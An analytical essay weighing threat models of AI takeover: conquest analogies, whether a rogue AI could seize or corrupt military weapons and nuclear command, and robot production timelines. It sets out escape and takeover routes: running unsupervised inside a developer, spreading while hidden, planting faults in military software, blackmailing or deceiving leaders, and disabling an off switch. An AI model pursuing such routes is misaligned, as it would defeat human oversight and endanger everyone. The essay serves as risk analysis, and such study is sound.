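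Kokotajlo treated alliances as central to conquest in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading more history. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror beats one rival, recruits the losers and uses them against the next. A reader added that conquest might then spread like a disease, with its final size depending mostly on how many people there are to conquer once an advantage is large enough for each victory to lead to another.

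That can't be the full explanation, or someone would have conquered the world already. Another reader noted that empires before modern times rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Distance slows messages, and generals start to want empires of their own. An AI with fast communications might escape both limits if its copies stay loyal.

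Historians object to the idea that a few Spaniards did the conquering. Readers of the talk cited Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which describes Mexico as home to many hostile peoples looking for allies against each other. The Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, saw the Spanish as useful newcomers in a war against an empire they hated. If an AI found human allies in this way, the number of soldiers on each side would depend on whom it had recruited. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too, and an AI might do the same to its allies.

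The Spanish also took control slowly and incompletely. For years they worked through local rulers and existing systems of tribute, and they didn't finish conquering Peru until 1572. The last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933. The Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, were much harder to defeat than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo replied that the decisive moment is when the losers miss their last realistic chance to expel the invader, even if the worst comes decades later. This seems the right test for takeover, though it makes the date of defeat hard to recognise at the time. The Mayan case should slightly encourage those who think humanity could win, because division, which greatly weakens a force in Lanchester's arithmetic, can protect people against an enemy who wins by seizing the centre.

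The sharpest dispute was over disease. Matthew Barnett argued in the comments that smallpox and other European diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. By some estimates, they killed 90% or more of the native population of the Americas. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro encountered.

Kokotajlo answered that if disease killed 90% of the people in an empire 10,000 times the size of the invading force, the invaders were still outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett thought this badly understated the damage, because a society that has lost nine in ten of its people no longer has a working chain of command or enough farmers. It may therefore lose almost all its power to resist. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three histories.

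Kokotajlo has a better case for Mexico than for Peru. Cortés was ruling through the emperor before smallpox arrived, and the epidemic killed his allies as well as his enemies. But that early rule ended in a revolt that nearly destroyed him, and his lasting victory came after the epidemic. In Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, disease wasn't a factor. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men, from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. This is good evidence that a small force can beat far larger ones without an epidemic, but weaker evidence about taking over a whole society, because Afonso only wanted the ports and had Portugal's support.

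It's also hard to say how often such gambles worked. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and both Cortés and Pizarro came close to the same end. Still, the conquests show that a tiny force can win, so a large material advantage doesn't guarantee humanity's safety. But Cortés had a base across the ocean that the Aztecs could never attack. A rogue AI whose computers were in known datacentres would be in a much worse position.

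### Why people dominate chimpanzees

Spaniards and Aztecs were the same species, so their wars are weak evidence of what a large gap in intelligence would do. Critics therefore favor Scharre's question about chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person and would probably win an unarmed fight, yet wild chimpanzees now survive mostly where people leave them enough forest.

Individual intelligence explains less of humanity's power over other animals than it first appears to. One person alone in a chimpanzee's forest, without tools or training, would struggle to find food. People have had brains of about the modern size for roughly 300,000 years and spent nearly all of that time in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Only a few million people were alive when farming began. Since then their numbers have grown more than a thousandfold and they have acquired rifles, chainsaws and aircraft, with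 no comparable change in their brains. Instead, each generation inherited more knowledge, and strangers became able to work together in larger numbers.

If accumulated culture and cooperation mostly explain past victories, the comparison with AI favours humanity more than critics suggest. People already have libraries, armies, supply chains and governments. A rogue AI would have to overcome all of these together, and being cleverer than any one person might not be enough.

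Critics can answer that chimpanzees had just as long and built nothing of the kind. Some difference in individual minds, probably in language and in learning from others, allowed human knowledge to accumulate. A fairly small difference between two minds may therefore have enormous results if it changes how fast knowledge accumulates. AIs might have another such advantage, because one copy can pass a new skill to the others in minutes, while each new surgeon has to train for years.

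An AI would also start with human culture, which a chimpanzee lacks. Companies train it on a large part of what people have written, so it inherits much of what they know about science, war and deception. It doesn't inherit factories, the habits of people who have worked together for years, or practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

The comparison also leaves out how the contest begins. Chimpanzees never designed humans, supplied their food or were able to examine their minds before releasing them. A fairer version would have a few gifted human children growing up among armed chimpanzees who controlled all the children's food. The children would lose any early fight and would have to make themselves useful for a long time before they could win one.

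## Who controls the weapons, and whether an AI could take them over

People still hold almost all the world's weapons. In October 2026 Steckler, a former company commander, set out three ways a rogue AI might overcome this disadvantage.

A misaligned AI could seize the existing arsenal. In the usual scenario, armed forces have already handed control of their drones and other systems to AI, which then turns the machines on them. It could also build its own arsenal, using its own factories, automated factories it has taken over, or people it has persuaded to do the work. Or it could threaten, blackmail or persuade leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Steckler also includes in this third route an AI that controls something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to resist.

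### Crewed, guarded and offline

The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. Steckler counts thousands of combat aircraft, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms in its arsenal. People crew and guard this equipment, and it is mostly offline, so an AI could capture the arsenal with software only if the military first replaced much of it with machines that don't exist yet.

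His figures hold up fairly well. The 2 million includes about 1.3 million people on active duty and nearly 800,000 reservists, and most of these people are in the United States rather than at foreign bases. The base count is an estimate from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants to close many of the bases. None of this weakens his argument much, since rifles are as hard to hack in the United States as they are abroad. But the figures bear almost entirely on the first route, because an order to stand down could idle a million soldiers without anyone touching their equipment.

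Even the drones the press calls "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, which does one job such as recognising a vehicle, rather than general models like Claude. People also have to switch on small drones and load larger ones onto catapults, which in Ukraine tend to break after about twenty launches.

Keeping equipment offline protects it only partly, because crews still load new software onto it. An AI that wrote or checked that software could plant a fault months in advance. It would have to get the fault past the testers, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%.

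### How fast armies change

Steckler thinks the military will be slow to give AI anything worth seizing. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. His study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), gives much more evidence. It isn't an independent check on his essay, but it draws on interviews with officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers.

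The study sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, training units to use new equipment, and the need for human approval. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. The Pentagon's Replicator programme began in 2023 and was supposed to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous drones within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly of a model that costs about $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat.

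Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, similarly argues that America's problem with military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that tighter constraints have pushed its adversaries towards deadlier choices. If institutions are the main thing holding AI back, that is less reassuring than a technical barrier would be, because a government could remove the obstacle faster than engineers could solve a hard technical problem.

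War gives governments a reason to remove the bureaucratic barriers that slow new weapons. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and now takes as little as two weeks. Even in the United States, a small firm, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers. He thinks shortages of batteries, rare earth minerals and basic chips would remain, because factories take time to build however urgent the need.

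The SpektreWorks case also matters for the second route. The firm may have as few as fifteen employees, and it copied its drone from an Iranian design. An AI with stolen money and a human front could perhaps run a company like that, but it would still be far from having an army. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, and buying parts on that scale would attract attention. The AI would also face the shortages that hold back the Pentagon, at least until it had its own factories.

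### Software moves faster than tanks

Office software faces far fewer obstacles than weapons do. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal site for chatbots and other generative AI, 54 days after the order to create it. Within about six months it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of everyone who works in American defence, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Those users had built 100,000 AI agents.

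AI also helps to choose targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US commanders used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. An official told Steckler or his sources that Maven's older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

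People still approve the strikes, but their approval means less as the number of targets rises. One officer checking 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have 17 seconds for each. American forces actually struck far fewer, about 13,000 in the first 38 days, or some 340 a day, and many officers share the work. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves a lot of room to decide what is appropriate.

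This creates a gap in the argument from slow adoption. AI may be unable to control tanks and helicopters directly for decades, while coming to supply much of what their commanders know. An AI that writes intelligence summaries and plans fuel deliveries could send a tank to the wrong place or leave it without fuel. In a real war, commanders would probably notice this within days, but they could only switch to working without the AI if enough people still knew how.

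### What autonomous weapons would give an AI

Steckler cites Omar Khursheed's *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, as a summary of the view he rejects. Khursheed's case depends on how far militaries are adopting AI, and that adoption is increasing. In April the US military announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* takes as a sign that autonomous weapons are now a permanent part of war. The Army has a programme to acquire millions of drones within two or three years.

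A weapon can be autonomous without being controlled by a general AI. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow explains that people usually call a weapon autonomous if it chooses its own targets or does something else significant without human oversight. Israel's Harpy has met that definition for many years. It circles until somebody switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into it. An American anti-ship missile picks the most valuable ship in a group.

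News reports described a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026 as fully autonomous, but Sparrow doubts that it was much of an advance on these earlier weapons. Its makers had designed it to recognise propane tanks, and its operators fired it towards a particular petrol station. A misaligned AI in a datacentre would gain nothing from such a drone unless it could load new instructions onto the drone and get somebody to launch it.

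Ukraine provides evidence for both sides. It has a strong incentive to add AI guidance to its drones, because the guidance costs as little as $300 a drone and, by one estimate, raises the share that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Yet every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In four years of desperate need, Ukraine has built a vast number of drones, and humans still control nearly all of them.

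Jamming could change this because it pushes armies towards autonomous weapons, which don't need a radio link to a pilot. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that it will fight mostly where connections are poor or absent. But a rogue AI would have the same trouble reaching a drone through jamming as the drone's owner would, so the AI would do better to corrupt the drones before they left the depot.

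In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he expects competition to push people out of many decisions once war moves faster than they can think, but that this will take decades. He also said that armies have battalions and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one, whereas a swarm of robots could coordinate all its members directly. An army organised like that would be very effective, but it would no longer have the layers of officers who might refuse an order.

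### Cotra's argument from self-defence

Steckler says critics commonly assume that geopolitical pressure will suddenly make the US military irreversibly reliant on AI. Ajeya Cotra gives a reason to expect this in an essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She thinks people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need it to find and fix security flaws before attackers use them. She argues that if one country's army runs on AI and moves at its speed, rivals will have to follow, and eventually every army will depend on AI completely.

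She thinks this would be extremely precarious, partly because of the shared training that worried Demski. The United States and China would each have an AI running its military as protection against the other's AI, but both AIs might be misaligned and work together against the two governments.

Cotra also describes a version in which one company's AI is far more capable than the others. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, but if AI speeds up AI research enough, that lead could become a huge gap in ability. The army might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect it from that same AI. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside party checking that they do.

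Her argument explains why an army might accept a risk it fully understood. Steckler's examples of horses and floppy disks don't rule this out, because in those cases a rich country could safely be slow to change. But she gives no date for "eventually", and an army could need AI without depending on it for everything. It could use AI to guard its networks, for example, and still have people crew its artillery. If Steckler is right about hardware, the danger she describes will appear first in cyber defence, intelligence and planning, while most of the weapons are still under human control.

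The two also disagree about how people will react to trouble. Steckler thinks the transformation would take long enough for the world to grow more alert to AI risks. Yudkowsky and Soares feared that a disaster would instead send people looking for better AI, which fits Cotra's logic. Both reactions are plausible, and an army could have both, banning AI from its missiles while buying more of it for its networks.

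### Why an AI could hardly seize the nuclear arsenal

In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, and nobody else has to agree. The president proves their identity with a code, the military sends an encoded order, and crews check the order before acting on it. In China the authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party.

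The military analyst P. W. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks no government will give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons. An American law passed for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Singer puts more weight on politics, arguing that leaders, especially autocrats, don't want to give away the most important decision of their lives. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Militaries want AI to find moving targets, while most nuclear targets are large, fixed and chosen in advance.

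These are good reasons to think that nobody will give an AI control of the arsenal. They don't directly address theft, since a rogue AI wouldn't abide by an agreement between Biden and Xi. To steal control of the weapons, the AI would need valid codes, a way into closed communication systems and crews who believed the order, so hacking alone would probably not be enough. It might need all of this again for each country it wanted to disarm or threaten.

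Deceiving the people who do have authority looks easier. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning of incoming missiles and decide how to respond. Singer warns that new hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, could cut this to under ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to fix on the first idea anyone suggests. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who had doubts about his computer warning system, correctly judged that its report of American missiles was a false alarm. An officer might have fewer doubts about an AI that had been right ten thousand times.

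A recent American mistake gives some idea of how this could go. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

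The journalist Sam Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, considers this a more realistic danger than a machine with bad intentions, because it happened under direct human supervision. The chatbot wasn't trying to deceive anyone, yet its error led to military preparations. An AI that wanted a confrontation could choose a more convincing lie and produce supporting documents. Officials caught the error when they checked, but the danger would grow if the people checking relied on the same model as the analyst.

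Starting a nuclear war would be an odd way for an AI to take over, at least early on, because, as Munroe noted, machines can't bomb people without also hitting computers. An AI that started a war with a false warning would also have no control over what happened next. Nuclear war makes more sense as a threat or a distraction, or for an AI that could already survive without people.

### Recruiting and coercing people

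An AI that can't access the weapons itself needs help from people who can. Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, suggests that an AI could search the whole world's population for the most promising recruits and contact only a few of them. It could pose as an employer, a foreign intelligence service or a superior officer, so many of its helpers might never learn that they were working for an AI.

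The AI's risk of exposure rises quickly with the number of people it approaches. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the contact, the chance that at least one does is 23% when the AI approaches five people and 92% when it approaches fifty. Real people would vary widely in how likely they were to report it, and the police might dismiss a report of a strange message as another scam. Still, a plan that needs a few people, such as a laboratory worker or a network administrator, is more likely to stay secret than one that needs the cooperation of an army.

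Getting an army to do nothing may take fewer people than getting it to attack, because one order from the top can hold back everyone below. The AI might blackmail a minister with stolen messages, convince a president that resistance would be suicidal, or fake the order. Singer notes that AI-generated images have already misled leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have shared such images.

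But soldiers would have to keep obeying an order to stand down, and some would ignore it once they could see an attack on their own country. Colleagues could replace a general who behaved strangely, and a blackmailed official could confess and expose the AI. Persuasion is probably most useful to the AI before any visible attack, when it only has to convince people that a cautious colleague is overreacting or that a safety check can wait.

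The AI would then have to do this in many countries. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes it secretly ruling through human puppets, perhaps as a hidden adviser in North Korea and behind an elected politician in the United States. The post concedes that different systems of government would need different methods and that synchronising them would be hard. If the AI took one country first, it would have to pause, and other AIs could take other countries in the meantime. Cortés could rule through a captive emperor because the Aztec state had only one, but there are now nine nuclear-armed states, and the ninth would still be very dangerous if the AI captured the other eight.

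Within each state, centralised military command may help an AI. Singer describes a Chinese effort to use AI to steer military operations from Beijing. This reduces the risk of a machine acting against the leadership's wishes, but deceiving a small group in Beijing could then be enough to misdirect many units.

### Many steps against many routes

Arithmetic supports Steckler's emphasis on the number of obstacles. Suppose a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of working. If the steps are independent, the plan has about a 3% chance of working.

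Critics reply that the AI needs only one plan to work. With twenty independent plans, each with that 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. The rise from 3% to 47% depends on the plans being independent, but in practice an AI that never escapes its developer's control fails at all twenty. The table keeps twenty plans of five steps each and varies only how many early steps they all share.

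| Steps that all twenty plans share | Chance that at least one plan works |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |
| All 5 | 3% |

Morgan S shows such overlaps with an attack graph, a method from computer security that maps the smaller goals an attacker might reach and which of them lead to others. In Morgan S's graph, the AI first runs without supervision somewhere inside the company, then spreads to more of the company's computers while staying hidden. From there it can steal money, get secret scientific data, find more computing power or plant backdoors in infrastructure. The routes separate again only near the end. Morgan S thinks the most likely ending is a new pathogen, which would bypass the army, so an argument about tanks covers only some of the routes.

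Most routes on that map share the same two or three early steps, so a figure somewhere in the middle of the table is a better guide than 3% or 47%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why blocking a shared early step helps more than blocking one of the twenty endings. If three steps are shared and people cut the AI's chance of completing the first from 50% to 10%, the total falls from 12% to about 2.5%, whatever the AI had planned for later. Blocking a single ending would hardly change the total.

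The 47% holds only if an AI can fail nineteen times and still try again. A failed attempt to steal money might go unnoticed, but a failed attempt to seize an airbase would not, and people would then be looking for the AI. If the first failure always exposed the AI, having twenty plans would only let it choose the best one.

The multiplication can also make takeover look too unlikely, because the steps may all depend on the same ability. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be brilliant, succeeding at each step 90% of the time, or mediocre, succeeding 10% of the time. An outsider who doesn't know which it is would give each step a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives about 3%. But the brilliant AI completes all five steps 59% of the time and the mediocre one almost never does, so the overall chance is about 30%. Adding more steps would still lower it, but much more slowly than the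 multiplication implies.

Steckler's arithmetic therefore works best for an AI of roughly human ability facing the armed forces of 2026. Such an AI would be good at some steps and poor at others, and it would have to get past guards, pilots and launch crews who don't need its help. For a superintelligence, the number of steps matters much less than how far its abilities extend. A weaker system can also face fewer steps if people depend on AI. As Morgan S points out, an AI that people had already put in charge of a large robot army might have little left to do except disable its off switch.

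## Whether an AI could survive without people, and whether it could kill them all

An AI that defeated every army would still need people to run the power stations and make its chips. If it killed them before machines could do this work, its own computers would stop. According to Coinlive, Buterin would call an AI generally intelligent if, given robot bodies, it could keep civilisation going after every human suddenly disappeared. That ability would be hard to measure, but no current AI has it.

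### What would fail first

The table gives approximate times for a large datacentre whose workers and suppliers all disappear on the same day. The real times would depend on the site, the season and luck.

| What the AI needs | What people do for it | When trouble would start |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Deliver fuel, balance supply and demand, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Backup generators | Refuel and service them | Often one to three days |
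| Cooling | Fix leaks and pumps, treat water | Minutes if the pumps stop, otherwise weeks or months |
| Working chips | Replace parts that fail | Months, with a slow decline over years |
| New chips | Run and repair factories, supply pure chemicals | Production stops within days, but the shortage takes years to matter |
| Mining and transport | Dig up, refine and move materials | When stocks of parts and fuel run out |

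Electricity would probably fail first. Automatic controls can balance a grid for a while, and a hydroelectric dam might run unattended for weeks. But coal and gas plants need regular fuel, and sooner or later a fault trips a switch that somebody has to reset.

Chips last much longer. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced any, more than half would still work after six years. So the difficulty of making chips is a good reason to think an AI couldn't survive without people forever, but a weaker reason to think it would fail quickly. An AI that could keep its power on would have several years to learn to make chips.

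The AI also wouldn't have to keep a whole country's grid running. Ten thousand H100 chips need about 11 megawatts and, on Epoch AI's central estimate, could run about 150,000 AI workers. A solar farm rated at around 60 megawatts, with enough batteries, could supply that power on average. Robots that could clean the panels and replace parts from a warehouse of spares might keep such a site running for years. But the site couldn't make its own chips, and a few survivors with explosives could destroy it. An AI with no robots therefore wouldn't survive if it killed everyone early, and one with a few good robots would be taking a serious risk.

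### The argument from logistics

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (November 2026), the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh argued that logistics and materials make extinction highly unrealistic this decade and for the foreseeable future. He has always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans. He objects that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He thinks their authors treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough attacker could hack.

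Kaveh names two obstacles. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however intelligent the planner is. He also thinks an AI couldn't prepare a coordinated attack on the whole world without someone noticing.

The programmer George Hotz, whose company makes hardware about as complicated as a mobile phone, gives examples of the delays Kaveh has in mind. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he describes suppliers who send the wrong part, devices that fail at random after 20 minutes and chips that warp in the oven. A boat from China takes three weeks, and an AI can't make it go faster. A chip takes three months to make even though people are "barely in the loop".

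In the chip example, a smarter manager couldn't shorten the three months by much, but a process that already needs few people would be easier to run without any. Such delays set a minimum time for a takeover but don't rule one out.

Some people who expect very fast progress in AI agree with part of Kaveh's complaint. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would soon produce AIs far better than human experts, but says almost nobody has worked out how long those AIs would need to build any particular technology. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and then estimating the time. It identifies only one public example, by the researcher Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it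 could double in size in weeks.

Kaveh is right that the critics' case has this gap. But the gap doesn't show that the answer would be "too long", and Binder's result for solar power suggests that it might be surprisingly short for some technologies.

### Turchin's robots without nanotechnology

Older takeover stories often avoid these problems with nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin explains that this is convenient because an AI could build the machines in secret within weeks, without human labour, and then move its computations onto them. The AI would no longer depend on a few datacentres that people can bomb, sabotage or unplug. But many people doubt that nanotechnology or superintelligence is possible, and find a story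 that needs both even less likely.

Turchin therefore imagines a world in which neither is possible. The AI takes over one country through human puppets, builds ordinary robots there, and then attacks everyone else. Many are humanoid so they can operate machines designed for people, and early robots build later ones. Turchin expects chip factories to be the main difficulty and thinks the build-up might take about a year.

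A year looks far too short, since a single advanced chip factory usually takes several years to build. Turchin also says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy and include secret datacentres that could survive retaliation. He suggests building it underground, which rules out solar power. He admits that hiding it could be hard and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack during this stage. An economy that size would need mines, power stations and a lot of shipping, so Kaveh's point about detection is strong here.

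Turchin is more convincing on what an AI would need than on how quickly it could get it. To rule a world without humans, it would need machines that do all the physical work humans do now. He allows that an AI without robots could still kill everybody and then stop running, or take control and make people do the work.

The second is probably more likely for an AI that wants to achieve anything afterwards. The writer Gregory Stock finds something like it reassuring, arguing in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that an AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. But being useful wouldn't keep people in charge.

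### How fast robots could multiply

The world doesn't yet have many robots that could replace human workers. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid output was doubling every six months. Tesla has since begun making humanoids in California, and Elon Musk has said the first could reach customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

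If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about a million in 2028 and 16 million in 2030. The total by the end of 2030 would be about 22 million, equal to 0.6% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Robots can work nights, but most current humanoids can do only a small part of what a mechanic or an electrician does. Growth from such a small base also seldom lasts for years without slowing down.

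Growth could speed up once robots make robots. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. If so, better software might soon remove one bottleneck, leaving the supply of robot bodies as the main limit.

*The industrial explosion*, an essay by Davidson and a co-author from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast that supply could grow with today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI labour to control it. One method uses the value American factories add in a year, which is about half the value of their buildings and machines. At that rate, factories that made only more factories might double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another.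 The simplest version gives five months, but complications raise that to about a year.

These figures are very rough. In the same essay they also describe the first doublings as taking "a few years", and the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six. But they expect growth to accelerate, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

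Sixteen doublings would turn 100,000 robots into about 6.5 billion, or four for every five people alive. The table shows how long that would take under different assumptions. The last column assumes that the growth rate doubles after every third doubling of the number of robots.

| Time for the first doubling | Steady growth | Growth that speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 years | 6 years |
| 3 years | 48 years | 18 years |
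| 6 years | 96 years | 35 years |

The answer varies from six years to almost a century. The table may overstate these times because it counts only robots that build robots, while people could also convert existing factories. The world already makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. But the table may also understate the times, because mines, power lines and chip factories would have to grow too, and the slowest of them could hold back the rest.

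Binder reached a similar figure by a different method. He used input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* reports that he found a doubling time of about a year, even with heavy regulation.

Many economists would find this hard to believe. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they accept that AI's abilities are exploding. They consider 4 or 5% more reasonable, and at 5% an economy takes 14 years to double. Their forecast covers the whole economy, so it doesn't rule out a small robot industry that doubles every year inside a large, slow-growing one. But Turchin's AI needs an economy about as large as today's, and on their view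 that would take a long time to build.

These figures suggest that an AI could be extremely capable for years before it could do without human physical labor. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects an AI able to match an AI company's researchers some time in 2027. If the trend in humanoid robot production held, manufacturers would have made fewer than half a million of them by the end of that year. This is probably the strongest form of the dependence claim, and the delay would give people time to notice that something is wrong.

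Those years still wouldn't be safe, because an AI could cause a war or take over a government without robots. Wennerberg also quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who puts the chance that misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally within a year at about 20%. That figure includes death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war.

### When people build the robots themselves

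Kaveh takes *AI 2027* as his main example of an unrealistic scenario. In its darker ending, however, companies and governments trust the AI and build the robots and factories themselves, partly because the United States and China each fear falling behind the other. The AI doesn't have to build an economy in secret, because the shipments are legal and customers want what the factories make.

This answers Kaveh's point about detection much better than his point about time. Inspectors could visit every factory and find nothing wrong, because the danger would lie in the goals of the AI running them. But the boats would still take three weeks. In the scenario, the robot economy is ready to replace people by mid-2030, which would require either a pace close to the table's fastest row or a wartime conversion of existing industry. Kokotajlo has said that he and his co-authors didn't expect events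 to go quite that fast. A later date would change the argument little, except that people would have longer to discover that the AI was misaligned.

People might also speed up the work before there are many robots. Davidson and his co-author expect an earlier stage in which AI tells each manual worker what to do and how. They guess that this would make individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gains would raise physical output to about ten times today's level. If they are even half right, the AI's dependence on people wouldn't slow it down as much as the robot figures suggest, so long as people were willing to follow its instructions.

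Buterin bases his reply about better defences partly on *AI 2027* itself. In that scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 people are almost as easy to kill with a disease as they are today. He estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and modest help for the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects up to about 18 others, so by this arithmetic even measles would barely spread.

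The multiplication assumes that the three measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. But Buterin claims only that a clean, sudden annihilation is unlikely, and he seems right about that. Kokotajlo largely agreed, saying he could imagine "something more like a messy war" and that he and his co-authors had kept the ending simple to save space.

He disagreed about who would win that war. In his scenario, the leading AI companies spend 2028 buying, merging with or crushing their competitors. By the time anyone could build the air filters and immune treatments, nearly all the firms able to build them would depend on the same misaligned AIs. Even good defences wouldn't be enough to win. If France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories.

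Finnveden doubted that local security forces, which Buterin's argument partly relied on, could compete with a national army's AIs. He preferred the idea of an army buying AI for its different units from several companies, though that would fail if the AIs colluded.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, up to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs win political leaders' trust but still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build the defences and when. That test is fair, but the critics should also have to say who would build the factories and when. Buterin has the better argument about extinction, and Kokotajlo has the better one about control, at least if everyone trusts the AI until its robots are ready.

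### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND examined extinction separately in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked whether anyone would survive if an AI tried to kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease, or malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to harm people.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes RAND's study as three simulations, but RAND calls it an analysis of scenarios. The results are therefore expert judgments about what is physically possible and don't give a probability.

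In Scientific American, Vermeer called pandemics and nuclear war more tangible worries than AI doom. Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war would be catastrophic but probably wouldn't cause extinction, even if an AI could set off every warhead in the world. People live in too many places for the explosions to kill them all, and there aren't enough weapons to contaminate all the land they could farm. The team also doubted that the smoke would darken the sky long enough to starve everyone.

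ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the RAND researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. They thought an engineered pandemic could plausibly lead to extinction, but the AI would need some other means, such as machines that could hunt for people, to reach communities that cut themselves off as soon as they heard about the outbreak.

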